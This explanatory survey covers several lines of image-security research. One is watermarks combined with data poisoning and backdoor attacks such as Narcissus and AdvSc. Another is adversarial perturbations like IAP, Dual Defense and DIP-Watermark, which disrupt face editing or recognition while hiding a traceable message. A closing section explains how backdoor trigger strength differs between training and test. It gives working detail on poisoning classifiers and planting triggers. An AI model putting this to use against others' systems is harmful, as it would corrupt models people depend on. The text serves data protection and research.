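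The theorems are more accurate about how the watermark's length should grow with image size. Tiny ImageNet images have 12,288 colour values, four times as many as CIFAR-10 images, so a watermark added on top of the attack should be twice as long. For two availability attacks, the AUROC was 0.950 and 0.974 with 1,000 marked values on CIFAR-10, and 0.960 and 0.964 with 2,000 on Tiny ImageNet. When the watermark and the attack use separate values, image size should not matter, and 1,000 marked values gave an AUROC above 0.99 on both datasets.

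Zhu and colleagues also prove that a detector with an unrelated random key can't tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and in their tests its AUROC was close to 0.5. This shows only that the watermark resists a very weak opponent. A universal watermark is identical in every picture, so someone with thousands of marked pictures could average them. The average would probably be a smooth image on which the fixed pattern stood out, revealing much of the key.

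### What happens to the poison

In theory, a watermark added on top of the poison does it little harm because the watermark is the same in every image, and a network can learn to ignore a constant pattern by shifting its inputs. When the trained network later sees images without the watermark, the shift acts like faint random noise, which most classifiers tolerate. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that grows with ε_w·√(q/d), so the bound is small when the watermark covers a small part of a large image.

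Separate values weaken the poison more directly, because the reserved values carry none of it. The bound on the harm grows with q·ε_p/√d. To keep the bound small, q should be at most of the order of √d/ε_p, which is 883 for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies this number. If it were 1, the limit would be below the 1,522 values that guarantee detection, and no length would satisfy both conditions. The theory alone therefore can't show that the two purposes are compatible in pictures this small. It also assumes a simple feed-forward network with two classes, while the experiments use larger image classifiers and up to 200 classes.

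### Backdoor attacks

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 image classifier. Narcissus and AdvSc are backdoor attacks that leave the labels of the poisoned pictures correct, which makes the attacks harder to notice. The poison and the watermark each had a budget of 16/255. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the watermark's AUROC. The attack success rate is the share of test pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

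| Marked values | Narcissus, on top | Narcissus, separate | AdvSc, on top | AdvSc, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.04% | 95.04% | 95.53% | 95.53% |
| 100 | 93.01%, 0.5522 | 91.30%, 0.9294 | 98.23%, 0.8036 | 96.81%, 0.9679 |
| 500 | 93.11%, 0.9509 | 95.03%, 0.9968 | 97.43%, 0.9218 | 95.79%, 0.9986 |
| 1,000 | 92.43%, 0.9974 | 92.03%, 0.9992 | 94.41%, 0.9809 | 84.39%, 0.9995 |
| 1,500 | 91.05%, 0.9997 | 80.60%, 1.0000 | 90.85%, 0.9959 | 56.11%, 1.0000 |
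| 2,000 | 90.37%, 1.0000 | 22.46%, 1.0000 | 79.97%, 0.9994 | 30.05%, 1.0000 |
| 3,000 | 90.02%, 1.0000 | 9.75%, 1.0000 | 74.82%, 1.0000 | 9.97%, 1.0000 |

With a watermark of 500 separate values, Narcissus worked as well as it did without one, and detection was nearly perfect. With 2,000, only about a third of the picture was left for the poison, and the attack mostly failed. With 3,000, the attack succeeded about as often as guessing among ten classes. The long watermark disabled the backdoor without ruining the models, which still classified 92 to 95% of ordinary pictures correctly.

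The Narcissus attack succeeded much more often when the watermark was added on top, with 90.37% success at 2,000 marked values. But some colour values could then change by up to 32/255 instead of 16/255. If the poison uses its full budget everywhere and its signs are unrelated to the key, the mean squared error rises from 256 to about 423, which lowers PSNR by 2.2 dB. The two arrangements therefore have different distortion in rows with the same number of marked values.

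Even a watermark placed on top can weaken the attack at some lengths. At 3,000 values, AdvSc lost about a fifth of its success. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this attack relies on the top left quarter of the picture, which gives it fewer effective values to work with.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Zhu and colleagues report no error bars. For example, the success rate of Narcissus with separate values rises from 91.30% at 100 marked values to 96.47% at 300, even though the poison has fewer values left to change. The collapse between 1,000 and 2,000 values is far too large to be noise, and it occurs with both attacks. At 1,000 values, the results were also similar on six other classifiers.

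For pictures of this size, about 500 separate values work well for both purposes. The larger change is hard to justify unless someone else made the poison.

### Availability attacks

Zhu and colleagues also tested two availability attacks, each with a strength of 8/255 for the poison and 8/255 for the watermark. UE (unlearnable examples) adds changes that make the training pictures so easy to classify that the model learns little from their real content. AP (adversarial poisoning) uses adversarial examples as training data. Each cell gives test accuracy and AUROC. Lower test accuracy is better for the owner, and a model trained on clean data reached 95.25%.

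| Marked values | UE, on top | AP, on top | UE, separate | AP, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.79% | 8.53% | 10.79% | 8.53% |
| 500 | 11.71%, 0.7810 | 8.71%, 0.8623 | 10.02%, 0.9930 | 15.84%, 0.8931 |
| 1,000 | 11.37%, 0.9499 | 10.58%, 0.9742 | 9.42%, 0.9991 | 21.87%, 0.9949 |
| 2,000 | 9.06%, 0.9992 | 10.48%, 0.9987 | 10.03%, 1.0000 | 38.62%, 1.0000 |
| 2,500 | 10.44%, 0.9996 | 12.68%, 1.0000 | 88.78%, 1.0000 | 36.79%, 1.0000 |
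| 3,000 | 9.99%, 1.0000 | 13.52%, 1.0000 | 91.79%, 1.0000 | 93.40%, 1.0000 |

With separate values, UE works perfectly up to 2,000 marked values and fails almost completely at 2,500, so an owner can choose any watermark length from 500 to 2,000. AP weakens gradually from the start, so every improvement in detection reduces protection. Even so, a model with 22% accuracy is useless to an unlicensed firm, so 1,000 values would be a reasonable choice for AP too.

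A watermark added on top barely affected either attack on CIFAR-10 but had a larger effect on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy after AP rose from 9.37% without a watermark to 22.17% with 5,000 marked values and 36.81% with 10,000. Detection was already perfect with 5,000 values, so the longer watermark, which covered most of the picture, only weakened the protection.

The watermark also lowers accuracy somewhat for licensed users, because a laboratory that removes the poison but leaves the watermark trains on slightly altered pictures. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 95.25% to 94.08% with 1,000 marked values at 8/255, and to 88.70% with 2,500 values at 16/255.

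### A few strong changes or many weak ones

An owner can adjust the watermark's amplitude instead of its length. Zhu and colleagues varied ε_w for the two backdoor attacks while keeping the number of marked values at 1,000. The cells again show attack success and AUROC.

| ε_w | Narcissus, on top | Narcissus, separate | AdvSc, on top | AdvSc, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 94.28%, 0.9114 | 94.21%, 0.8297 | 98.68%, 0.8132 | 91.68%, 0.8655 |
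| 8/255 | 93.76%, 0.9535 | 92.69%, 0.8948 | 98.88%, 0.9427 | 87.48%, 0.9651 |
| 16/255 | 92.43%, 0.9974 | 92.03%, 0.9992 | 94.41%, 0.9809 | 84.39%, 0.9995 |
| 32/255 | 90.66%, 0.9998 | 80.17%, 1.0000 | 60.04%, 0.9999 | 36.45%, 1.0000 |

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but weakens the backdoor more. This happens even when the watermark and the poison use separate colour values and the poison has the same amount of room in every row, so a strong watermark also interferes with what the network learns.

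The gain in the score is q·ε_w, so 500 values at 16/255 add as much as 1,000 values at 8/255. When the watermark is added on top of the poison, the random variation is also the same, and the results are similar. With Narcissus, for example, the AUROC was 0.951 for the shorter watermark and 0.954 for the longer one. When the watermark and the poison use separate values, the shorter and stronger watermark should be better, because its key picks up less random variation and more values are left for the poison. With AdvSc, 500 values at 16/255 gave 95.79% attack success and an AUROC of 0.9986, compared with 87.48% and 0.9651 for 1,000 values at 8/255.

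When the poison and the watermark change separate values, the total budget is the larger of their two strengths, so making the watermark weaker than the poison does not reduce the largest change. It is therefore probably best to give both signals the same amplitude and make the watermark only as long as detection requires. Making the watermark stronger than the poison would raise the total budget.

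Narcissus at 4/255 and 8/255 is an exception to the general pattern. Detection was better with the watermark added on top of the attack than with the two on separate values. The theory does not explain this. Zhu and colleagues fixed the random seed that selects the marked values, so the result may come from an unusually good or bad draw.

### When a network reads the watermark

A random key protects the watermark from the poison almost automatically. A poison that changes every colour value by 16/255 typically shifts the score by about 0.063 × √3,072, or 3.5, while a watermark of 500 values adds 31. But the key can only be used to detect whether a watermark is present. Reading the 64-bit messages of Wang and colleagues requires a trained decoder, which lacks this built-in protection.

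When Wang and colleagues used a single decoder for pictures with and without the poison, the poison raised the bit error rate from 0.50% to 0.98% at a budget of 8/255, and from 0.64% to 2.90% at 16/255. They also tried two versions with a second decoder for poisoned pictures, which lowered the error rate on those pictures at 16/255 to 1.33% and 0.81%. The version with 1.33% had a stronger watermark, which changed the picture more (a PSNR of 45.82 dB for the watermark alone, compared with 48.21 dB for the other). Its error rate was lower than the other version's at 8/255 (0.38% against 0.51%) but higher at 16/255, so a stronger watermark did not always make up for interference.

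Another way to prevent interference is to add the watermark only once the poison is removed. GEAA, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, embeds the watermark while an authorised user restores the pictures. The two signals never have to share an image, but the published copies have no readable watermark. Wang and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 26.46% for the watermark in restored ImageNet pictures. They had to adapt GEAA to these larger pictures, so its designers might get better results.

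### Separate budgets for foreground and background

Strength can also be divided within a single attack, according to where people are likely to notice a change. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave the foreground of a picture a smaller perturbation budget than the background, for example 4/255 and 20/255. They call this a "dual-perturbation attack", but both parts are meant to fool a classifier, and there is no watermark.

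To find the foreground, Tong and colleagues used either an outline of the main object or DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look. The attack then searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ) + λ · S(x + δ)

L is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. S is the share of predicted attention that falls on the foreground. A strong change to the background could draw attention there, and the weight λ sets how much the attack tries to prevent this. Like the weights that balance the objectives used to train an encoder, λ sets a trade-off, while the two budgets are strict limits.

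The search starts from a random perturbation within both budgets. At every step, it splits the perturbation into foreground and background, moves each part in the direction that raises the objective, and cuts each back to its own budget. It then merges the parts before calculating the next step, so each part adapts to the other.

The main tests limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. If each region fills half of a 224 × 224 picture, this allows a typical change of about 2 levels per colour value in the foreground and 19 in the background. A classifier trained to resist ordinary attacks of size 2 was right less than 10% of the time. Training on the two-budget attack improved accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The ordinary defence's weak result is unsurprising, since the background change was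 ten times the size of the attacks it was trained on. The test set had only 100 pictures.

In most cases, DeepGaze II predicted that over 90% of attention would stay on the foreground, and a moderate increase in λ raised this share without weakening the attack much. These are predictions, not observations of human viewers, and they probably favour the attack because it uses the same model to keep the background inconspicuous.

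A designer could apply the same idea to a watermark by putting the marked values in the background and giving them a larger budget. Zhu and colleagues found that fixing the watermark in one corner made little difference to detection or to the poison, so the marked values don't have to cover the whole image. With separate values and one key per image, raising ε_w from 16/255 to 20/255 would reduce the required length from 1,522 to 974. However, cropping the picture to its main subject would remove the watermark.

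## Can one trained encoder protect a face and make it traceable?

A neural network can learn to alter a portrait so that face-editing software ruins it, while a hidden message stays readable in the result. Two systems from 2023 did this, and a related system from 2024 targeted face recognition instead. All three did both jobs in tests, though the disruption works best on programs used in training. The designers weighted several losses rather than giving either purpose a perturbation budget.

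### Three losses that compete

These systems have the same parts as the Universal Secret Adversarial Perturbation: an encoder, a decoder and a target model to mislead. But here the encoder receives the photograph as well as the message, so it can fit the change to each face. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_image · L_image + λ_attack · L_attack + λ_message · L_message

L_image grows with the visible change, L_attack with how well the target model still works, and L_message with the errors in the decoded message. The two systems from 2023 also train a network to tell altered photographs from clean ones, as *HiDDeN* does.

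The attack and the message both require changes to the picture, which the image loss penalises. They can also conflict. The owner wants to be able to read the message from the new picture that face-editing software produces, as well as from the original. But the attack is meant to ruin that new picture, and may make the message unreadable.

The designers have to decide what counts as damage, because an edited portrait can be spoiled in many ways and to any degree, while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

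### Disrupting edits to hair, age and glasses

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Information-containing Adversarial Perturbation for Combating Facial Manipulation Systems*, designed IAP for a social media platform. The platform assigns each uploaded portrait a unique 64-bit number, adds a perturbation containing that number to the public copy, and keeps the original in a database. Suppose someone downloads a young woman's portrait and uses an editing program to make her look old. If the perturbation disrupts the program, the result is visibly distorted. If it doesn't and the forger uploads the aged portrait, the platform reads the number, retrieves the original, detects that the two differ, and blocks the upload.

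The team trained the encoder against four editing programs. StarGAN, AttentionGAN and Fixed-point GAN change hair colour, gender and age, and HiSD adds glasses. The attack loss compares a program's output for the protected portrait with its output for the original. Earlier attacks compared the outputs pixel by pixel using the mean squared error, which can be a poor guide to how much of the face remains. In one illustration, a picture with an error of 0.14 still showed the face clearly, while one with an error of 0.03 had lost some facial features.

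IAP compares features instead:

L_attack = cos(F(G(x)), F(G(x′)))

Here x is the original portrait, x′ the protected one, and G the editing program. F is the list of features that a network computes after learning to recognise attributes such as hair colour and age. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and training lowers it. The team counted an attack as successful if the cosine was at most 0.7. The attack succeeded on 98.5 to 100% of portraits, depending on the editing program, at a PSNR of 36.2 dB.

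Training with mean squared error instead reduced success to 56.9% on StarGAN and 83.2% on HiSD. The team also judged success by feature similarity, which favours the feature-level loss, so some of the gap may reflect the measure more than the damage a person would see.

The message has to survive the same programs. Zhu and colleagues noticed that editing changes a portrait's frequency content, most of all with HiSD and StarGAN. A message confined to the affected frequencies would be lost, so they damage random frequencies during training, before the decoder receives the picture. A module cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and computes the strength of 64 frequencies in each block. It divides these strengths by random numbers from 1 to 100, shrinks results below 1 towards zero, and converts the block back into pixels.

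JPEG uses fixed divisors that remove mostly high frequencies. With random divisors, the encoder cannot rely on any particular frequency, so it learns to spread the message over many of them. Universal deep hiding, by contrast, relies mainly on high frequencies.

Although the decoder's training included no edited portraits, it got only 1.11% of the bits wrong after editing by HiSD and 0.59% after StarGAN. Without the module, the error rates were 48.36% and 46.83%, little better than guessing. MBRS, an existing watermark trained to survive JPEG compression, had error rates of 10.99% and 11.54%. The other two programs caused no errors in either IAP or MBRS.

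The decoder's output also shows whether a portrait is protected. The raw value for each bit is close to 0 or 1 if the portrait is protected and usually nearer to 0.5 if it isn't. The average distance from 0.5 separated 3,000 protected pictures from 3,000 unprotected ones with an AUROC of 0.9999, even though both groups included edited pictures.

### Combining an existing attack and watermark

A simpler design would apply a good watermark and a good attack one after the other. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the MBRS watermark and three attacks. I-FGSM computes a new perturbation for each image in many small steps, PG trains a network to produce perturbations, and CMUA uses the same pattern for every image. They scaled all the changes to a PSNR of about 36 dB.

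| Design | Bit error after HiSD | Attack success on HiSD | Bit error after StarGAN | Attack success on StarGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS, then I-FGSM | 38.39% | 100.0% | 40.62% | 100.0% |
| I-FGSM, then MBRS | 38.28% | 100.0% | 39.56% | 100.0% |
| MBRS, then CMUA | 29.62% | 96.1% | 23.51% | 99.1% |
| CMUA, then MBRS | 27.78% | 96.0% | 15.92% | 99.1% |
| MBRS, then PG | 18.92% | 95.0% | 14.08% | 99.1% |
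| PG, then MBRS | 16.75% | 92.2% | 12.95% | 98.2% |
| IAP | 1.10% | 99.0% | 0.58% | 100.0% |

The worst combination on HiSD had an error rate of 38.39%, 37.29 percentage points above IAP's. For a 64-bit number, that means about 25 wrong bits instead of fewer than one. The best combination still had about 11 wrong bits. Adding the watermark last always reduced the errors, but the choice of attack mattered much more than the order.

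IAP is clearly better than all six combinations, but the test doesn't show that joint training is the reason. MBRS already lost about 11% of its bits to HiSD without any attack, so the attacks added roughly 6 to 27 points. The rest of the gap is between the MBRS and IAP watermarks, and only IAP's had the random-frequency module. A fairer test, which Zhu and colleagues don't report, would train IAP's watermark without the attack loss and then add a separate attack.

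### Disrupting a face swap

*Dual Defense* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) protects photographs against FaceSwap, a widely used open-source program. FaceSwap has one encoder shared by everybody and a separate decoder for each person. To put Ben's face on Anna's photograph, a forger passes the photograph through the shared encoder and then through Ben's decoder, which draws Ben's face in place of hers. To prevent this, Anna adds a 30-bit message to her photograph before posting it. The message might stand for her identity or the date.

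At each training step, the watermark encoder adds a message to Anna's photograph, and FaceSwap processes the result with both decoders. Anna's decoder reconstructs her face, while Ben's is meant to produce the swap. The attack loss is the mean squared difference between the two decoders' activations just before the final layer. Lowering it makes Ben's decoder produce something closer to Anna's face.

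The team first tried pushing the swap as far as possible from its normal result, but training broke down because the watermark encoder's early pictures were already badly distorted and this loss rewarded further distortion. Using a reconstruction of Anna's unmarked photograph as the target also failed, because the early marked pictures were too far from it. A reconstruction of the marked picture works better because its quality improves along with the encoder.

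The message decoder joins the training after 30 of the 2,500 passes through the training pictures, once the marked photographs look reasonable. It learns to read the message both from the marked photograph and from the swap. Multiplying out the published weights gives the total loss:

L = 0.4 · L_pixel + 0.05 · L_structure + 0.05 · L_attack + 2 · L_message

L_pixel is the mean squared change to the photograph, and L_structure compares the low-frequency structure of its brightness before and after marking.

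Zhang and colleagues measured disruption with FaceNet, a face recogniser. They divided the rate at which it recognised Ben in the disrupted swaps by the rate for ordinary swaps. A value of 0 means FaceNet recognised Ben in none of the disrupted swaps, and 1 means the protection had no effect. The table gives results for two collections of face photographs, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. "New people" means a pair of people whose FaceSwap model was not used to train the watermark.

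| Training data | Test data | PSNR | Relative recognition as Ben | Bit accuracy before swap | Bit accuracy after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | same people | 31.78 dB | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| VGGFace2 | new people | 30.12 dB | 0.197 | 0.957 | 0.868 |
| VGGFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 30.02 dB | 0.027 | 0.974 | 0.843 |
| CASIA-WebFace | same people | 31.83 dB | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
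| CASIA-WebFace | new people | 31.54 dB | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.937 |
| CASIA-WebFace | VGGFace2 | 31.32 dB | 0.216 | 0.962 | 0.841 |

The protection carries over to new people, but less reliably. In the worst case, swaps passed as the intended person about a fifth as often as without protection, and about five of the 30 message bits were wrong. These tests use newly trained decoders but still use FaceSwap, so they don't show what would happen with a different swapping method.

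JPEG compression weakens both purposes. On VGGFace2, relative recognition rose to 0.022 at quality 90, 0.162 at quality 50 and 0.298 at quality 30. Bit accuracy after swapping fell to 0.882, 0.846 and 0.818. In a separate comparison, relative recognition at quality 50 is 0.014 instead of 0.162, and the paper does not explain the difference. With either figure, Dual Defense did better than three competing attacks without a message, which scored between 0.396 and 0.703.

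The attack accounts for most of the visible change. When the team removed the attack loss, PSNR on VGGFace2 rose from 31.8 to 42.1 dB, so the typical change to a colour value was less than a third as large. Wang and colleagues found the same imbalance in their watermarked unlearnable pictures. Removing the attack loss on VGGFace2 also raised bit accuracy after swapping from 0.923 to 0.988, so the attack had interfered with the message. On CASIA-WebFace, however, bit accuracy was 0.986 with and without the attack.

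The interference makes convincing forgeries somewhat easier to trace than spoiled ones. On VGGFace2, the message was usually easier to read in pictures where the attack had failed. After compression at quality 30, for example, bit accuracy was 0.818 for all swaps but 0.932 for those that FaceNet recognised as Ben. Even then, two wrong bits out of 30 could identify the wrong person.

### Misleading face recognition

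Much the same team then adapted the idea to face recognition. *DIP-Watermark* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) hides a 50-bit identity number in each photograph on a platform. A stranger who runs the photograph through a face recogniser should get a match with the wrong person, while the platform can still read the number and learn whose picture it is. The number is easier to preserve than the messages in the other two systems because a recogniser doesn't produce a new picture. It only has to survive ordinary processing such as compression.

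A face recogniser converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and two photographs match if their embeddings are similar enough. The attack loss is

L_attack = 1 − cos(F(x′), F(t))

where F gives the embedding, x′ is the protected photograph, and t is a photograph of somebody else. Lowering the loss makes the recogniser confuse the owner with that person. The team also considered moving the embedding away from the owner without a particular destination, but this made training unstable, as it had with face swapping.

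The team calls the attack "information-guided" because the encoder combines the features of the message with those of the photograph, so the message shapes the change. The message does not determine who is in t. Training uses random messages, and the loss pulls the embedding towards t whatever the message is. The encoder therefore has to learn many different changes that all have the same misleading effect but decode to different numbers.

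The platform doesn't know which recogniser a stranger will use. Adding up the attack losses for several known recognisers tends to produce stronger, more visible changes to the image that still work poorly on other models. Zhang and colleagues instead use meta-learning, which simulates attacking an unfamiliar model during training. They use two recognisers to calculate updates to the encoder and a third to test those updates.

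For each of the two recognisers, they compute the attack loss and make a trial update to a temporary copy of the encoder. They mark the photographs again with this copy and measure how well the new versions fool the third recogniser, how much they differ from the originals, and how well the decoder reads them. The final update to the real encoder combines the original losses with those from the trial, so a change that fools only the recogniser used to compute it brings little benefit.

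Meta-learning raised average attack success across six recognisers from 36% to 54%. Structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for an identical picture, also rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Since the attack became stronger and the change less visible, meta-learning seems to have reduced the conflict between the losses rather than just favouring one of them.

The next table shows attack success on recognisers that the team left out of training. PGD is a standard attack that carries no message, and FakeTagger is an existing watermark added to PGD's output. LFW and CelebA are collections of face photographs.

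| Recogniser | DIP-Watermark, LFW | PGD, LFW | PGD and FakeTagger, LFW | DIP-Watermark, CelebA | PGD, CelebA | PGD and FakeTagger, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 32.6% | 31.1% | 26.5% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 37.6% |
| IRSE50 | 81.0% | 78.8% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 38.0% |
| ArcFace | 38.1% | 36.7% | 5.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| MobileFace | 71.6% | 75.5% | 48.3% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 36.4% |
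| FaceNet | 64.3% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| CosFace | 35.5% | 26.6% | 3.0% | 39.3% | 37.8% | 29.0% |

DIP-Watermark fooled most recognisers about as often as PGD did, and fooled FaceNet much more often on LFW photographs, even though it also carried a message. Its bit accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.8%. After JPEG compression at quality 30, bit accuracy on LFW was still at least 95.8%, but attack success on IRSE50 fell from 81.0% to 65.5%.

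In the DIP-Watermark experiment, adding FakeTagger to PGD preserved at least 98.4% of the message's bits but weakened the attack. In the IAP experiment, adding MBRS to I-FGSM preserved the attack but lost the message. The results probably differ because the message and the attack were tested under different conditions in each experiment. For DIP-Watermark, the decoder read the message from an unedited picture, but the attack had to work on an unfamiliar recogniser. For IAP, the decoder read the message after an editing program had redrawn the face, while the attack targeted a program its designers knew.

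The success rates are the share of protected photographs that match the person in t, at a threshold that would wrongly accept 1% of pairs of strangers. They don't directly measure privacy, because a photograph can match that person and still match its owner, and a database search might then return both. The team doesn't report how often the protected photographs still matched their owners.

Tests of two commercial services are even harder to interpret. Face++ gave an average confidence of 65.5 that the protected photograph and t showed the same person, compared with 65.0 for PGD. Aliyun gave 43.9, compared with 41.5 for PGD. The team used 100 photographs and didn't report the confidence for unaltered photographs or the score at which each service declares a match, so the figures don't show whether the protected photographs would have fooled the services.

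### Do loss weights set strengths?

A loss weight, unlike a budget, does not limit the visible change. It determines how much one loss can rise in exchange for a drop in another. At the end of ideal training, no small adjustment to the encoder can lower the total loss, so any weighted improvement in one loss is offset by the others. Dual Defense weights the attack loss by 0.05 and the pixel loss by 0.4, so lowering the attack loss by one unit justifies at most 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 units of extra pixel loss. The total change to the picture depends on how far the attack loss can be lowered at that rate, which differs between target models and datasets.

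In practice, training also may not find the best solution. Zhang and colleagues varied the attack weight in Dual Defense on CASIA-WebFace and kept the other weights fixed. The weights below are the values before the final multiplication by 0.5.

| Attack weight | PSNR | Relative recognition as Ben | Bit accuracy after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.2 dB | 0.755 | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 31.8 dB | 0.009 | 0.986 |
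| 0.2 | 29.2 dB | 0.175 | 0.922 |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 strengthened the attack, as expected. Doubling it to 0.2 made the picture worse, the message less readable and the attack weaker. The results may vary between training runs, and the team reports only one per setting, but a designer can't count on a higher weight producing a stronger attack.

Weights can't be compared across systems because they mainly compensate for losses with very different scales. DIP-Watermark weights the attack 2,000 times more than the message (100 to 0.05), while IAP weights the message 4,000 times more than the attack (10 to 0.0025). Both systems mislead their targets and recover nearly all message bits. With equal weights, DIP-Watermark's attack success was 12.5% or less on every recogniser, and its message accuracy was slightly lower than with the final weights.

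IAP also lets the platform adjust the strength after training, by multiplying the encoder's change by a factor β before adding it to the original photograph. Making the change about 30% smaller, for example, raises PSNR from 36 to 39 dB. The message's bit error rate after HiSD was nearly the same at both levels, 1.10% at 36 dB and 1.11% at 39 dB. Zhu and colleagues don't report attack success at 39 dB, so the effect on the attack is unknown. The factor β directly controls visibility, but it scales both purposes together, so dividing the strength differently between them requires training a new encoder.

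Weights and a budget can be used together, as Zheng, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Adaptive Equilibrium*, do for an attack without a message. Their universal pattern has to disrupt four editing programs within one fixed budget, so the weights only decide how much attention each program receives in training. The weight for program i is

w_i = exp(L_i/T) / Σ_j exp(L_j/T)

L_i is a running average of the attack loss for that program, which is high when the attack is doing badly. The constant T determines how strongly training concentrates on the hardest program. This weighting raised success on HiSD from 92.1% with equal weights to 99.9%, and average success from 97.3% to 99.9%. An encoder with two purposes could in principle use the same rule to shift training weight between the attack and the message, with a limit on distortion to keep the picture presentable.

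### Programs outside the training set

IAP's near-perfect disruption rates were measured on the four programs its encoder was trained against. Zhu and colleagues also tried two others: SimSwap, which replaces one face with another, and Wav2Lip, which makes the lips in a video follow a new soundtrack. The attack failed on both. The decoder still read the messages without error, but the paper shows only one example for each program.

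Zheng and colleagues left out each of their four programs in turn and trained on the other three. Their results show how misleading it can be to test only on familiar targets.

| Program left out | Success when included in training | Success when left out |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AGGAN | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| AttGAN | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| HiSD | 99.9% | 3.6% |

StarGAN and AGGAN are built alike, so a pattern that disrupts one will usually disrupt the other. AttGAN and HiSD process the requested edit differently, and the pattern almost never worked on them unless it was optimised for them. Four other disruption methods in the same comparison did even worse on these two. A 99% success rate on four known programs is therefore little evidence of how well the pattern would work on a fifth.

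Dual Defense has been tested only against FaceSwap, which dates from 2017. DIP-Watermark's lower success rates are more informative, because they come from recognisers left out of training. None of the three teams tested a diffusion model, the type of network behind many current image generators, so these results don't show whether the methods protect a face from today's editing tools.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

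Several recent systems embed a message for tracing but do not try to disrupt face manipulation. In *All in One*, Wu, Wang and Guo (2026) argue that earlier attempts to combine disruption with tracing are fragile and carry too little data, and that disruption can interfere with legitimate editing. Their watermark stores the positions of 68 points on the face as 136 coordinates, along with a 16-bit source number. If someone swaps the face, the visible points no longer match the stored coordinates, and the mismatch shows which parts have changed.

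With the watermark, pictures of 256 × 256 pixels have a PSNR of 44.3 dB, compared with about 36 dB for IAP at the same size. The two systems used different versions of the CelebA photographs, so the gap is only approximate, but it fits with the 10 dB that Dual Defense gained when its designers removed the attack. Wang and Guo also co-wrote *Adaptive Equilibrium*, which keeps the attack and drops the message, so they are now pursuing the two purposes separately.

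*WaveGuard* (2025) and *SAiW* (2026) likewise combine deepfake detection with source tracing and aren't designed to prevent the forgery. *Towards Generalized Proactive Defense against Face Swapping with Contour-Hybrid Watermark* (2025) uses no face-swapping programs in training, so that the watermark won't become specialised to one of them. Dual Defense instead trains its decoder on FaceSwap's output. IAP's low error rates after editing suggest that a decoder doesn't need face-swapped examples if the training distortions are varied enough.

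*Boosting Active Defense Persistence* (2025) replaces the message with data poisoning. Its perturbation is meant to disrupt existing deepfake models and to spoil models that a forger later trains on the protected pictures. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it disrupted an average of 99.4% of CelebA portraits across the four programs used to create it. When they created it without HiSD, one of the four, it disrupted 0.1% of portraits edited with HiSD.

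## Why can a backdoor trigger have one strength in training and another at test time?

A backdoor trigger creates an association in the model during training and activates it at test time. The trigger's strength, meaning its amplitude, can differ between the two stages because the poisoned training pictures and the test inputs are separate pictures.

The attacker also has different reasons to keep the trigger faint in training and at test time. Whoever assembles the training data may check the images and remove odd ones. At test time, perhaps nobody is checking, or the trigger may be a real object in front of a camera. Most early work therefore assumed that the training trigger must be faint and the test trigger can be strong. Flynn and colleagues instead assume that the test strength is limited and the attacker can freely choose the training strength.

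### Faint in training, strong at test time

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on face recognition systems, such as those that control entry to a building. One trigger was a pair of reading glasses. After training on poisoned portraits, the system recognised different people wearing the glasses as the person the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 50 poisoned portraits in a training set of some 600,000.

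An attacker can make a trigger, such as a pair of black glasses, faint by blending it into a training portrait. Each pixel under the trigger becomes a weighted average of the portrait and the trigger, with the trigger's weight called the blending ratio. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this ratio as a compromise between hiding the trigger and planting the backdoor. At a ratio of 0.2, a black frame darkens a white pixel from 255 to 204, while at a ratio of 1 it makes the pixel black. Real glasses worn in front of a camera always have a ratio of 1, so a physical attack with a blended training trigger uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

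In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) gave the two strengths separate symbols and measured the effect of raising the test-time strength. They poisoned pictures of handwritten digits, without changing the labels, by adding a ramp that gradually brightened each picture from left to right. In training, the ramp reached 30 levels out of 255 at the right edge, which is hard to see on the dark background. At test time, they added ramps of 30 to 80 levels to pictures of other digits. The table shows how often the network then answered "7", the attacker's chosen digit.

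| Share of training 7s poisoned | Test strength 30 | Test strength 40 | Test strength 60 | Test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| 30% | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| 40% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 90% |

The other three target digits in the comparison showed the same pattern. A stronger test trigger can partly make up for less poison, without making the training data more conspicuous. Barni and colleagues add that a training strength of 40 would make the attack even more effective, but all the results in their table use a training strength of 30.

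A ramp is hard to detect in a detailed photograph, so the attack on traffic signs used a sinusoid, a pattern of soft vertical stripes, with an amplitude of 20 levels in training. The network learned the stripes, but the trigger often had to be rather strong at test time to outweigh the sign itself. Poisoning more of the training pictures did not help much.

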